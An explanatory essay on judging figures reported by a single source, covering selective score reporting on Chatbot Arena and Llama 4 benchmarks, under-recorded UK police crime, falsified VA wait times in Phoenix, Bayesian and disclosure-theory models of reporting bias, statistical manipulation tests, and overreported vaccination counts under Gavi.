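In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of AI models. Anyone could type a prompt there, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turned the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Ignoring ties, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of votes, and a 10-point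 lead to about 51 percent.

Developers could test unreleased models on LMArena under anonymous labels, see the scores and then decide which models to release. LMArena ran the tests, so the developers did not produce the scores, but the public never saw the scores of the versions that developers held back.

Singh and colleagues combined datasets covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the anonymous models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

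The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta had gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, but their paper reports inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Under the formula above, the first result would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

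LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The objection is strong because the size of the gain depends directly on that spread. LMArena's analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what the formula gives if σ is 5.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. LMArena was right, but a developer that publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best score among 27 identical copies would on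 average be about 20 points too high.

In practice, some of a developer's versions really are better than others, and LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. Suppose that true quality varies between versions with standard deviation τ, in addition to measurement noise with standard deviation σ. The winner's measured lead over the average version is then larger than noise alone would produce, but on average only a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of it is real. With 27 versions and both standard deviations at 10 points, the winner would appear about 28 points better than average but would really be about 14 points better. The two sides may have seemed to be arguing about different things because testing many versions can both improve the released model and exaggerate the improvement.

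Votes cast after release can gradually remove the exaggeration. If a model collects 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after, all weighted equally, about half the inflation remains. With 9,000 votes after release, about a quarter remains. LMArena said that the bias quickly goes to zero, which is reasonable for a popular model but does not help people who read the score on launch day. New votes also cannot correct for a developer choosing the version that best suits the site's voters, if those voters have different tastes from the developer's customers.

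The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and believed that only certain companies knew they could test privately. They acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

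LMArena's September 2025 policy still allowed developers to test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. LMArena marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived after release. Singh and colleagues had wanted it to publish every score and limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. If every score were published, outsiders would know how many versions had been tested and could correct for it. Without that number, they can't tell whether a score of 1,300 came from a single try or was the best of 27.

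A developer can take selection further by choosing the best-scoring model separately for each test. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then be genuine even though no single model had achieved all of them. An outsider could discover this by running all the benchmarks on the released model.

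### Crimes the police did not record

When someone reports an incident to the police, an officer decides whether it was a crime and, if so, which one. A force that the public judges by its crime total has a reason to record fewer incidents as crimes.

In 2013 a Metropolitan Police officer, James Patrick, claimed that officers across England and Wales massaged crime figures to keep them low. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* quotes him as calling this "common knowledge at every level". In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, withdrew its National Statistics quality mark from police-recorded crime. *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics* (Shaw, 2014) reports that the Authority cited accumulating evidence that the underlying data might be unreliable. An inquiry by the House of Commons Public Administration Select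 Committee raised concerns about the figures that April.

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces, then examined all 43 forces in England and Wales. Its inspectors took a national sample of 6,880 reported crimes and checked whether the police had recorded each one (HMIC, *Crime Recording*, 2014). The reports dated from November 2012 to October 2013 (HMIC, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*).

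The police failed to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them. The share was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offences. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary estimated that more than 800,000 reported crimes went unrecorded each year. Adding them would have increased the recorded total by about 23 percent.

HMIC found that police forces had correctly classified 96 percent of the crime records it reviewed. Forces made more mistakes when they cancelled records, which they may do if further information shows that no crime took place. Of the 3,246 cancellations that inspectors reviewed, 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape. A check of only how existing records were classified would have missed most of the problem.

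HMIC looked for dishonest manipulation but found little hard evidence. Officers made many allegations in an online survey, but none came forward with proof. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the recording rules. However, several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. The inspection therefore gives much stronger support to Patrick's claim that the figures were too low than to his claim that officers everywhere knowingly manipulated them.

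The 19 percent is an estimate for the whole country, because the samples from individual forces were too small to compare reliably. It may be too low, because HMIC concentrated on the kinds of report where it expected to find crimes and acknowledged that others, such as reports of antisocial behaviour, might contain more. Inspectors began with incidents that people had reported to the police, so the audit could not find unreported crimes. An outsider repeating the audit would need the original reports, including those that never became crime records, and would have to apply the recording rules to them afresh.

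Under-recording distorts a trend only if the share of crimes missed changes. If the police always failed to record 19 percent of reported crimes, the recorded total would be too low, but its percentage changes would be correct. If they went from recording 81 percent to 90 percent while reported crime stayed the same, recorded crime would rise by 11 percent.

Police representatives said in 2014 that recording had improved since the period HMIC examined, according to BBC News' *Police fail to record one in five of all crimes*. Later audits suggest that it did improve, at least for rape. UnHerd (2026) reports that forces correctly recorded 88.3 percent of rape offences in 2014 and 93 percent in the 2021–25 audits. With the same number of reports, that change alone would raise recorded rapes by about 5 percent, which can make a force look worse when its recording has improved.

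The police figures had not regained their quality mark, now called accreditation, by the end of 2024. The Scottish Police Authority's *Recorded Crime and Official Statistics Accreditation in the UK* (2024) lists them as official statistics but not accredited ones. The Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) is labelled as accredited, but it combines police records with the national crime survey, so its label does not establish that the police series has regained its own accreditation.

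The survey has had problems too. The Office for Statistics Regulation suspended its accreditation in 2022 over quality concerns (*Crime and Security*) and restored it in 2024. The regulator's *OSR statement on statistics from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* advises people to use both sources.

### Invented entries

In Phoenix, some staff entered information they knew was false. The hospital measured an existing patient's wait from the "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the appointment. If a veteran asked for 1 March and the first opening was 20 April, the clerk should have entered 1 March, giving a wait of 50 days. Many clerks instead offered 20 April and entered that as the desired date, so the computer recorded a wait of zero.

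The VA Office of Inspector General asked 40 clerks and supervisors how they chose the desired date, and 30 said they based it on the next available appointment or the doctor's availability. The hospital's data showed no wait for 66 percent of existing patients' primary care appointments in fiscal year 2013. Some of those zeros may have been correct, since a patient can ask for a day that is free.

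Staff also altered bookings afterwards. Supervisors told clerks to review appointments with waits of more than 14 days, and 11 of 34 staff familiar with these reviews said they "fixed" such appointments or had been told to. They rebooked the patient for the same time but with a later desired date. Seven of them described a method that overwrote the original booking.

For new patients, the recorded wait began when a clerk created the appointment or put the veteran on the official waiting list. Of 55 staff asked, 28 said they had printed out patients' details or received such printouts, and some kept them in their desks for days or weeks before creating the appointment or adding the veteran to the list. Inspectors found about 1,400 veterans on the official list and eventually more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

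The inspector general's team worked out the true waits by taking random samples of completed appointments and checking the records for the earliest sign that each veteran had wanted care. The figures for the whole year come from 226 appointments in the VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). The other figures come from the office's final report.

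| Primary care in Phoenix | Hospital's figure | Inspector general's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited more than 14 days, fiscal year 2013 | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

For new patients, most of the discrepancy came from the time between the veteran's request and when the appointment was created. For patients as a whole, it came mainly from wrong desired dates. At least a quarter of the 226 new patients had received some care from the Phoenix system, for instance in the emergency department, so a wait of 115 days did not always mean 115 days without treatment.

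The director used the hospital's figures in her self-assessment and received a pay rise and an award of $8,495, both of which VA later rescinded. The clerks' motives are less clear, and a false entry does not prove that the person who typed it meant to deceive. Some clerks admitted manipulating dates because of pressure to meet the goals, but 10 of the 30 who used the wrong desired date said that someone had taught them to do so. Only about 53 percent of the primary care clerks had completed the required training.

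Senior officials had less excuse, because the VA had described many of these practices in an April 2010 memorandum and called for eliminating them, and the inspector general had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. Even so, in May 2013 a senior official waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the scheduling rules.

In May and June 2014 the Department of Veterans Affairs conducted its own national audit, visiting 731 facilities and interviewing more than 3,772 staff. Healio's *VA releases results from Nationwide Access Audit* (2014) reports that 13 percent of scheduling staff had been told to enter a date other than the one the veteran had requested. The auditors found at least one such case in 76 percent of facilities. They noted that a different date might sometimes be appropriate, and concluded that the 14-day target had been unrealistic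 because there were too few appointments.

The 76 percent does not necessarily show a worse problem than the 13 percent, because it depends on how many people the auditors interviewed at each facility. If 13 percent of clerks everywhere had received such instructions, interviewing ten at each facility would turn up at least one case in about 75 percent of them. The inspector general pointed out that the department had not independently verified the audit's results. Clerks may have withheld some cases from their own employer, so the true share could be higher. The inspector general's separate investigations at 93 sites confirmed that manipulation was widespread.

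As with GAO's check of clearance statistics, recalculating the average from the hospital's own data would have reproduced the false zeros. An outsider would have had to ask the veterans what date they had wanted, or find an earlier trace of the request in a referral, telephone log or medical record. Staff had destroyed many of the printouts, so even the inspector general could not identify the veterans listed on them or confirm that they had ever received an appointment. Phoenix had also not switched on some of the scheduling system's controls for logging changes to records, which limited the search for deliberate manipulation. At the inspector general's request, VA switched them on at all its medical facilities.

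## What can be inferred from a figure with one source

In Phoenix and in the police forces of England and Wales, inspectors found the errors by going through records that outsiders never see. Most people judging a body have only its published figure. They can still learn something from it, but how much depends on what they already believe about the body's bias, and the figure does little to correct a mistaken belief.

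### Levels and trends

A reported figure r is the sum of three terms:

r = v + b + e

The true value is v. The reporting bias, b, is the systematic gap between the report and the truth, intended or not. The noise, e, is random error, such as occasional typing mistakes, that tends to cancel out over many reports.

Suppose a training agency reports that 70 percent of its trainees found work. The true rate could be 70 percent with no bias, or 60 percent with an upward bias of 10 points. In general, lowering the true rate and raising the bias by the same amount leaves the reported rate unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More reports from the agency would average out the noise, but they couldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same reports.

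People judging a body often care more about whether its figure is improving than about its level. A steady bias need not distort the trend, because it cancels out when they subtract one year's figure from the other's. Suppose the noise in each year's figure has a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two years then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a rise from 70 to 75 is fairly good evidence of improvement. If the bias also changes between the years, and that change has a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined error has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which is larger than the rise.

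The bias is most likely to change when a new definition, target or payment is introduced, which is often when the people judging the body most want to know whether its results have improved.

Judges can infer more from a figure if they know the direction of its bias. If a funder pays an agency for every trainee in work and the agency reports a rate of only 30 percent, the true rate is unlikely to be much higher, because the agency had a strong incentive to find more successes. The reported rate is therefore a rough upper limit, even if nobody knows the size of the bias. For the same reason, an unflattering sole-source figure is usually more convincing than a flattering one.

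### A worked example

A judge can use Bayes' theorem to combine a report with earlier beliefs. Suppose the judge expects a true value of 50 (standard deviation 10) and a bias of 5 (standard deviation 5), and the noise averages zero (standard deviation 2). All three are normally distributed and independent. The judge therefore expects a report of 50 + 5 = 55, with a variance of 10² + 5² + 2² = 129. The producer reports 70.

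The report is 15 points higher than expected, and the judge should divide those points among the true value, the bias and the noise in proportion to their variances. This assigns 15 × 100/129 = 11.6 points to the true value, 2.9 to the bias and 0.5 to the noise, so the best estimate of the true value is 61.6. The remaining variance is 100 × 29/129 = 22.5, so the report cuts the standard deviation of the judge's estimate by more than half, from 10 to 4.7.

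Further data from the same producer would add very little. Even if the producer eliminated the noise altogether, the remaining variance would be 100 × 25/125 = 20, a standard deviation of 4.5. Larger samples and monthly reports cannot reduce the judge's uncertainty below that if they all have the same bias.

The answer also depends heavily on what the judge believed about the bias. A trusting judge who put the standard deviation of the bias at 1 would estimate the true value at 64.3. A judge who had little idea of the bias and put it at 20 would estimate 53.0. The report of 70 is at most 1.5 standard deviations above what any of these judges expected, so none of them has much reason to think they were wrong about the bias.

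The example assumes that the bias does not depend on the true value. In practice, a producer may exaggerate more when its results are poor. In the extreme case, it reports 70 whatever happens, and the judge should ignore the report and keep the original estimate of 50. Something similar happened in the Troubled Families Programme, where 132 councils reported 100 percent and nobody could have told from the figures which of them had done best.

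### What a second source adds

A second source can reveal bias even if it is not very precise, because it measures the same true value without the producer's errors. The table continues the example and gives the standard deviation of the judge's estimate for different sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Producer's figure | 4.7 |
| Producer's figure without any noise | 4.5 |
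| Producer's figure and an unbiased second source with noise of 10 | 4.3 |
| Producer's figure and an unbiased second source with noise of 5 | 3.4 |
| Producer's figure and a second source with noise of 5 and its own, unrelated bias of 5 | 3.9 |
| Producer's figure and a second source with noise of 5 that shares all the producer's bias | 4.7 |

An unbiased second source with five times the producer's noise helps more than removing the producer's noise. But a second source that shares the producer's bias is almost useless, however independent its staff are. An outside firm could share that bias if it drew its sample from a list after the producer had removed the failures.

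The gap between two sources is the difference between their biases plus the noise in both. Suppose the second source in the fourth row measures 58. The gap is then 12 points, and noise alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 5.4, so some bias is likely. The judge's estimate of the true value falls from 61.6 to 59.9. A gap of 5 points could easily be noise. If the second source may have a bias of its own, even a large gap does not show which source is wrong. The judge then needs to know how each source defined the outcome, chose its cases and dealt with missing data.

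### The case for trusting a sceptical audience

Some economists have argued that a producer cannot gain by hiding bad results, because a sensible audience will assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie but can be vague. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

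Economists call this process unravelling, and Smith illustrates it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students average 2.9, so an employer will treat each of them as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing their average. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal theirs too. This continues until employers treat any silent student as a 2.0.

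Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman can always report everything he knows, so he will withhold something only if doing so leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of the product. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if withholding made him overestimate some products, it would also make him underestimate others. The salesmen with those underestimated products would have disclosed everything instead. Withholding therefore cannot mislead the buyer.

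This argument holds only under several conditions. If sole-source figures met them, the people judging a body would have less need of a second source. For example, a hospital that published nine of its ten waiting times would gain nothing by omitting the tenth.

The theory assumes that producers cannot lie. Milgrom assumes that the salesman can conceal data but cannot misreport them, perhaps because he can demonstrate the product or because the law forbids false advertising. In Grossman's main case, buyers can check the seller's statement after the sale and enforce a guarantee. This assumption often fails for sole-source figures because nobody can currently repeat the measurement. The theory therefore applies mainly to selective disclosure, in which the published results are true but others are missing.

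The audience must also be suspicious enough of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A legislature that reviews a programme once every few years gets little such feedback.

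Disclosure must also have a low cost. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosing one costs c. If producers with values below some threshold t stay silent, the audience assumes a silent producer's value is t/2, the average for that group. A producer at the threshold gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, producers with values below 0.2 stay silent.

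Recent work qualifies this result. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure becomes possible again if firms can also spend money on messages that nobody can verify. A weak firm then reveals its value by how much money it is willing to waste. But when an outcome with partial disclosure also exists, full disclosure fails a standard test for choosing between them. This seems sensible, since under full disclosure, firms that could not afford to verify their values would spend their entire value on revealing it. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, another 2026 paper by the same economists, finds that small costs need not prevent full disclosure if audiences read reports imperfectly. Weak firms have more reason to disclose when the audience might mistake them for stronger ones.

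### When nobody knows whether a result exists

The audience must also know there is something to disclose. Milgrom assumes the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests letting the amount of information vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, but does not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the model now associated with his name, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be uninformed.

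Suppose the true value v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The producer holds a result with probability p, and any result it publishes is accurate. It wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible, so it will publish every result above some threshold t and withhold every result below it.

A silent producer may have no result. This happens with probability 1 − p, and its true value is then 1/2 on average. Or it may be hiding a result below t. This happens with probability pt, and the average value is then t/2. On seeing silence, the judge should therefore estimate

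[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A producer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing it and staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Let s be the square root of 1 − p, so that p = 1 − s². The equation becomes t² = s²(1 − t)². Since t lies between 0 and 1, it follows that t = s(1 − t), and therefore

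t = s/(1 + s)

The probability of silence, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to s. The share of silent producers that are hiding a result, pt/s, simplifies to 1 − s.

| Chance that the producer holds a result | Producer withholds results below | Producer is silent | Silent producers that hold a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% of the time | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% of the time | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% of the time | 90% |

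Even when the judge is 99 percent sure that a result exists, the producer can hide the worst 9 percent of results. That share falls slowly as the judge becomes more certain, because it depends on the square root of the doubt. To halve it, the judge would have to cut the doubt from 1 percent to about a quarter of a percent.

The judge's estimates in this model are right on average, because the estimate after silence correctly allows for hidden results. But the judge cannot tell an honest producer with no result from one that is hiding a result, and gives both the same estimate. A producer with no result and a true value of 0.8 gets an estimate of only 0.41 if p is 0.5. A careless judge who averaged only the published results would get 0.71 in the first row, although the true average is 0.5. If the whole audience treated silence as average, producers would withhold every result below 0.5, however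 likely they were to have results.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that full disclosure also fails in several later models in which the amount of evidence varies and the sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. Drug companies, for example, need not promptly disclose clinical trial results they receive before a drug is approved, according to *Not Only What But also When*, which extends Dye's model to two periods. An investor who hears nothing therefore cannot be sure whether the company has the results yet.

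Publishing a list of tests before anyone runs them would reduce this doubt. It would also help when developers can report only the best of several tries, as they could on Chatbot Arena. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only some of a salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This works because the buyer knows how many items there are.

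### Tests that need only one source

Another approach is to search the producer's figures for patterns that honest data would be unlikely to contain. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) did this with air-pollution reports from Chinese cities. The government called a day a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index was no higher than 100. From 2003, a city needed at least 80 percent blue-sky days in a year to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85 percent, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* (Chen, Jin and colleagues). Blue-sky days also counted towards the government's annual environmental rating of each city. A city with an index just above 100 could therefore gain a lot by reporting a slightly lower number.

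Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They used a test by the economist Justin McCrary, which estimates how common readings are just above and just below a cut-off, then subtracts the logarithm of the second estimate from the logarithm of the first. If readings just below the limit were twice as common as those just above it, the result would be ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Without manipulation it should be close to zero, because no city can control its air quality precisely enough to land just under the limit.

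The test used each pollutant's concentration rather than the index, because the index formula can itself create a jump. For sulphur dioxide, honestly reported index values would be about three times as common just above 100 as just below it.

The 2013 version of the paper found that 61 cities, or 55 percent of those tested, had suspiciously many readings of PM10, a form of fine dust, just below the limit. Chance alone should have produced about five or six such cities. The researchers also tested two arbitrary cut-offs and found no jumps there except a few that they attributed to sparse data. This makes it harder to blame the jumps at the real limit on a general quirk of the readings.

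The evidence of manipulation is weaker for sulphur dioxide. The paper's introduction reports no sign of it, but a later passage reports suspicious jumps in 26 cities and another puts the number at 19. Sulphur dioxide caused only about 9 percent of the days that missed the blue-sky standard, compared with 74 percent for PM10, so cities had less reason to alter it. If 26 is correct, either some cities manipulated readings that seldom determined whether a day met the standard, or the test produces too many false alarms.

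The researchers call their evidence suggestive, and a jump does not prove fraud. Some cities temporarily closed factories to meet their targets, which did clean the air. Closures can produce many days somewhat below the limit, but they should not produce a sudden drop exactly at it. The test also does not measure how many days a city altered. A stronger statistical result means more confidence that there is a jump, not necessarily a larger jump.

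The more serious weakness is that a city can cheat without creating a jump. Ghanem and Zhang acknowledge that subtracting a fixed amount from every reading would shift the whole distribution and leave it smooth. They think this unlikely because a city would need to know the distribution of its readings for the whole period to avoid a jump, but subtracting a fixed amount doesn't require that knowledge. Interfering with the equipment could have a similar effect. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors.

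The researchers also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. The visibility readings provided a rough second source because they came from weather stations, which were not judged on the pollution targets. In nine pairs, the two cities reported different pollution under at least some of the same conditions, mostly on clear days with little wind. A false report is harder to notice on a clear day. However, local geography could explain some of the differences, and the method does not show which city in a pair was at fault. Finding out how far a city's readings were from the truth requires an independent measure of its air, such as the satellite data that Greenstone, He and colleagues used when China automated its monitors.

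Other tests use digits. When measurements have several digits, each final digit should usually appear about 10 percent of the time, but people who invent numbers often favour some digits over others. Among 1,000 figures, about 100 should end in zero, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so 150 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. However, staff may have produced the extra zeros by rounding. First digits follow Benford's law in many data sets that range from very small to very large numbers. Under this law, the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9. The law is little use for percentages or for waiting times that all fall within a narrow range.

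Reported figures can also be too uniform. Suppose 20 clinics each treat 100 patients, and each patient has an 80 percent chance of recovering. Chance alone would give the clinics' recovery rates a standard deviation of 4 points. The odds against all 20 rates falling between 79 and 81 percent would be more than a billion to one.

The Troubled Families figures would have failed such a test. The average council's target was about 776 families. Even if each family had a 99 percent chance of success, a council working with that many would succeed with all of them only about once in 2,400 times. Yet 132 councils reported a 100 percent success rate. The test would have shown that this was not an ordinary success rate, but not that it came from councils filling their targets.

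These tests work best when someone alters individual numbers, especially near a threshold. They are much worse at detecting a narrow definition or missing cases, because the remaining numbers are genuine. For example, the crimes that English and Welsh police failed to record left no unusual digit patterns in the published totals. A producer that knows about a test can also avoid it, for example by lowering a reading of 104 to 93 instead of to 99, just below the threshold.

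Failing a test is more informative than passing it. Suppose half of all producers manipulate their figures, and a test flags half of the manipulators but only 5 percent of honest producers. A flagged producer then has a 91 percent chance of being a manipulator, while a producer that passes still has a 34 percent chance of being one.

### Reputation, later events and whistleblowers

A producer that expects to be judged again may report honestly to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long seen reputations and brand names as ways to make sellers keep their promises without an outside enforcer. Company managers also reveal more bad news than simple disclosure models predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet.

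Concern for reputation encourages honesty only if exaggeration is likely enough to be exposed. If a producer would gain 10 by exaggerating and lose 100 if exposed, honesty is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. For a sole-source figure, that chance may be much lower. A good reputation may also mean only that nobody has been able to check the producer's figures. It is better evidence if it comes from other figures by the same producer that outsiders have also measured.

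Sometimes later events expose a false figure. Grossman argues that sellers would have no reason to reveal their true quality unless some event after the sale rewarded them according to it. For example, buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A seller who offers a full warranty pays for the breakdowns, so a warranty costs less for the maker of a good car. A funder could likewise hold back part of an agency's payment until tax records showed whether its trainees had kept their jobs.

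Checking a producer's figures against later outcomes works less well for rare failures. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year if its maker's safety figures are true and a 5 percent chance if they are false. A year without an accident multiplies the odds that the figures are true by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. After ten such years, the odds have risen by about half. An accident is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the figures are false by five, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

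Whistleblowers can reveal what a producer has left out, which none of the statistical tests can do reliably. But they may see only part of an organisation and may lack proof. For example, inspectors could confirm only part of what the police officer James Patrick claimed about crime figures.

The possibility of a leak can make a judge think better of silence. In Dye's model with p at 0.9, suppose that half of all withheld results leak and the producer suffers no penalty beyond the judge learning the truth. A smaller share of the producers that remain silent are then hiding anything, so the judge rates silence more favorably, and the withholding threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.30. Leaks still help overall, since only about 15 percent of results stay hidden instead of 24 percent. To make producers withhold less than they would without leaks, the judge must also punish those it catches. In this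 example, a penalty above about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale would bring the threshold below 0.24.

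## What a second measurement has shown

Statistical tests and whistleblowers can suggest that a figure is wrong, but showing how wrong it is usually requires measuring the same thing again. Researchers have done so for vaccinations, school enrolment, air pollution and the test scores of AI models, and a US oversight board reviewed the claimed successes of a secret surveillance programme. The discrepancies range from an official count almost twice the independent one to a difference of about a point between scores.

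### Vaccination counts

In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds childhood vaccination in poorer countries, began paying governments by results. A country received an upfront investment and then, according to Gavi, $20 for each additional child who had all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The country's own health service counted the children.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers about their children's vaccinations and check vaccination cards where families have them. The comparison covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The 51 countries in Gavi's scheme, which paid $20 for each additional child vaccinated, had reported 13.9 million additional children. The surveys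 implied 7.4 million, with a 95 percent interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. The survey estimate would have earned the countries about $150 million, but Gavi had paid out $290 million.

The gap looks much smaller when measured by coverage, the share of all infants who are vaccinated. The economists Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman later estimated that Gavi's payments led 41 African countries to overstate their coverage by 5 percent, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. The two results are compatible because Gavi paid for increases in the number of children vaccinated. If a country with a million infants raises its true coverage from 60 to 64 percent, it vaccinates 40,000 more children. If it overstates the new coverage by 5 percent, it reports 67.2 percent, or 72,000 more children, which overstates the increase Gavi pays for by 80 percent.

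It is less clear how much of the gap the payments caused. Official coverage worldwide rose from 81 to 90 percent after Gavi's launch in 1999, according to the University of Washington, while Lim and colleagues' survey-based estimate rose from 70 percent in 2000 to 74 percent in 2006. The gap was about 11 points when the scheme began and 16 points in 2006, so most of the 2006 gap existed before the payments. Lim and colleagues also found large gaps during an earlier international campaign built around coverage targets. But after allowing for differences between countries and years, they found that joining Gavi's scheme significantly widened a country's gap.

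That finding depends partly on a statistical model, because most countries do not run a survey every year. Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *Towards universal childhood immunisation*, reviewed the model at Statistics Norway for the Norwegian aid agency. It estimates the missing survey result S from the last survey before that year, the next survey after it and the official figure A for the year itself:

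S = β₀ + β₁S(past) + β₂S(future) + β₃A + error

Lim and colleagues tested the model by hiding a fifth of the survey results and predicting them from the rest. It did about as well as a standard method. The model is least reliable at the end of the series, where there is no later survey. For example, Cambodia's coverage rose sharply between 1999 and 2001, and the model would not have shown the rise without the 2001 survey. The over-reporting was statistically significant in countries' sixth and seventh years in the scheme, which fall in this less reliable period at the end of the data.

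Gavi objected to the financial estimate. Using coverage estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, it put the overpayments at $30 million to $40 million. It also pointed out that the study had combined the upfront investments with the later rewards, and Roll-Hansen and colleagues agreed that this was a problem. The investments depended on a country's target, so a country that exaggerated its results in those years earned nothing extra. This weakens the claim that Gavi overpaid by $140 million, but it does not affect the count of children. Even WHO and UNICEF's figures implied only 9.5 million additional children, 4.4 million fewer than governments had reported.

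Gavi had checked governments' figures by having its auditors recount the paper records at randomly selected health centres and compare the totals with the reported ones. Yet countries that did well in these audits tended, if anything, to have larger gaps between their official figures and the survey results. A recount, like GAO's recalculation of the clearance statistics, cannot reveal errors in the records themselves.

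### Why clinics and surveys disagreed

Roll-Hansen and colleagues also sent researchers to Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia for one or two weeks each to find out how the official numbers came about. Some of the causes they found involve no false reports. Vaccination is free in Malawi, so mothers from Mozambique often cross the border for it. Their children appear in Malawian clinic records but not in a survey of Malawian households. The six Malawian districts with the largest gaps between clinic records and the survey all border Mozambique. Clinics also vaccinate children slightly over the age limit and may record them as infants, because the form has no other way to account for the dose.

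Errors in population figures can widen or narrow the gap. Researchers estimate how many children were vaccinated by multiplying a survey's coverage rate by the number of infants, so this survey-based count will be too low if a country has more infants than its statisticians think. Statisticians can also overestimate the number of infants. When a new census lowered the estimate for Maputo, Mozambique's capital, official coverage there rose from 66 percent to an impossible 120 percent.

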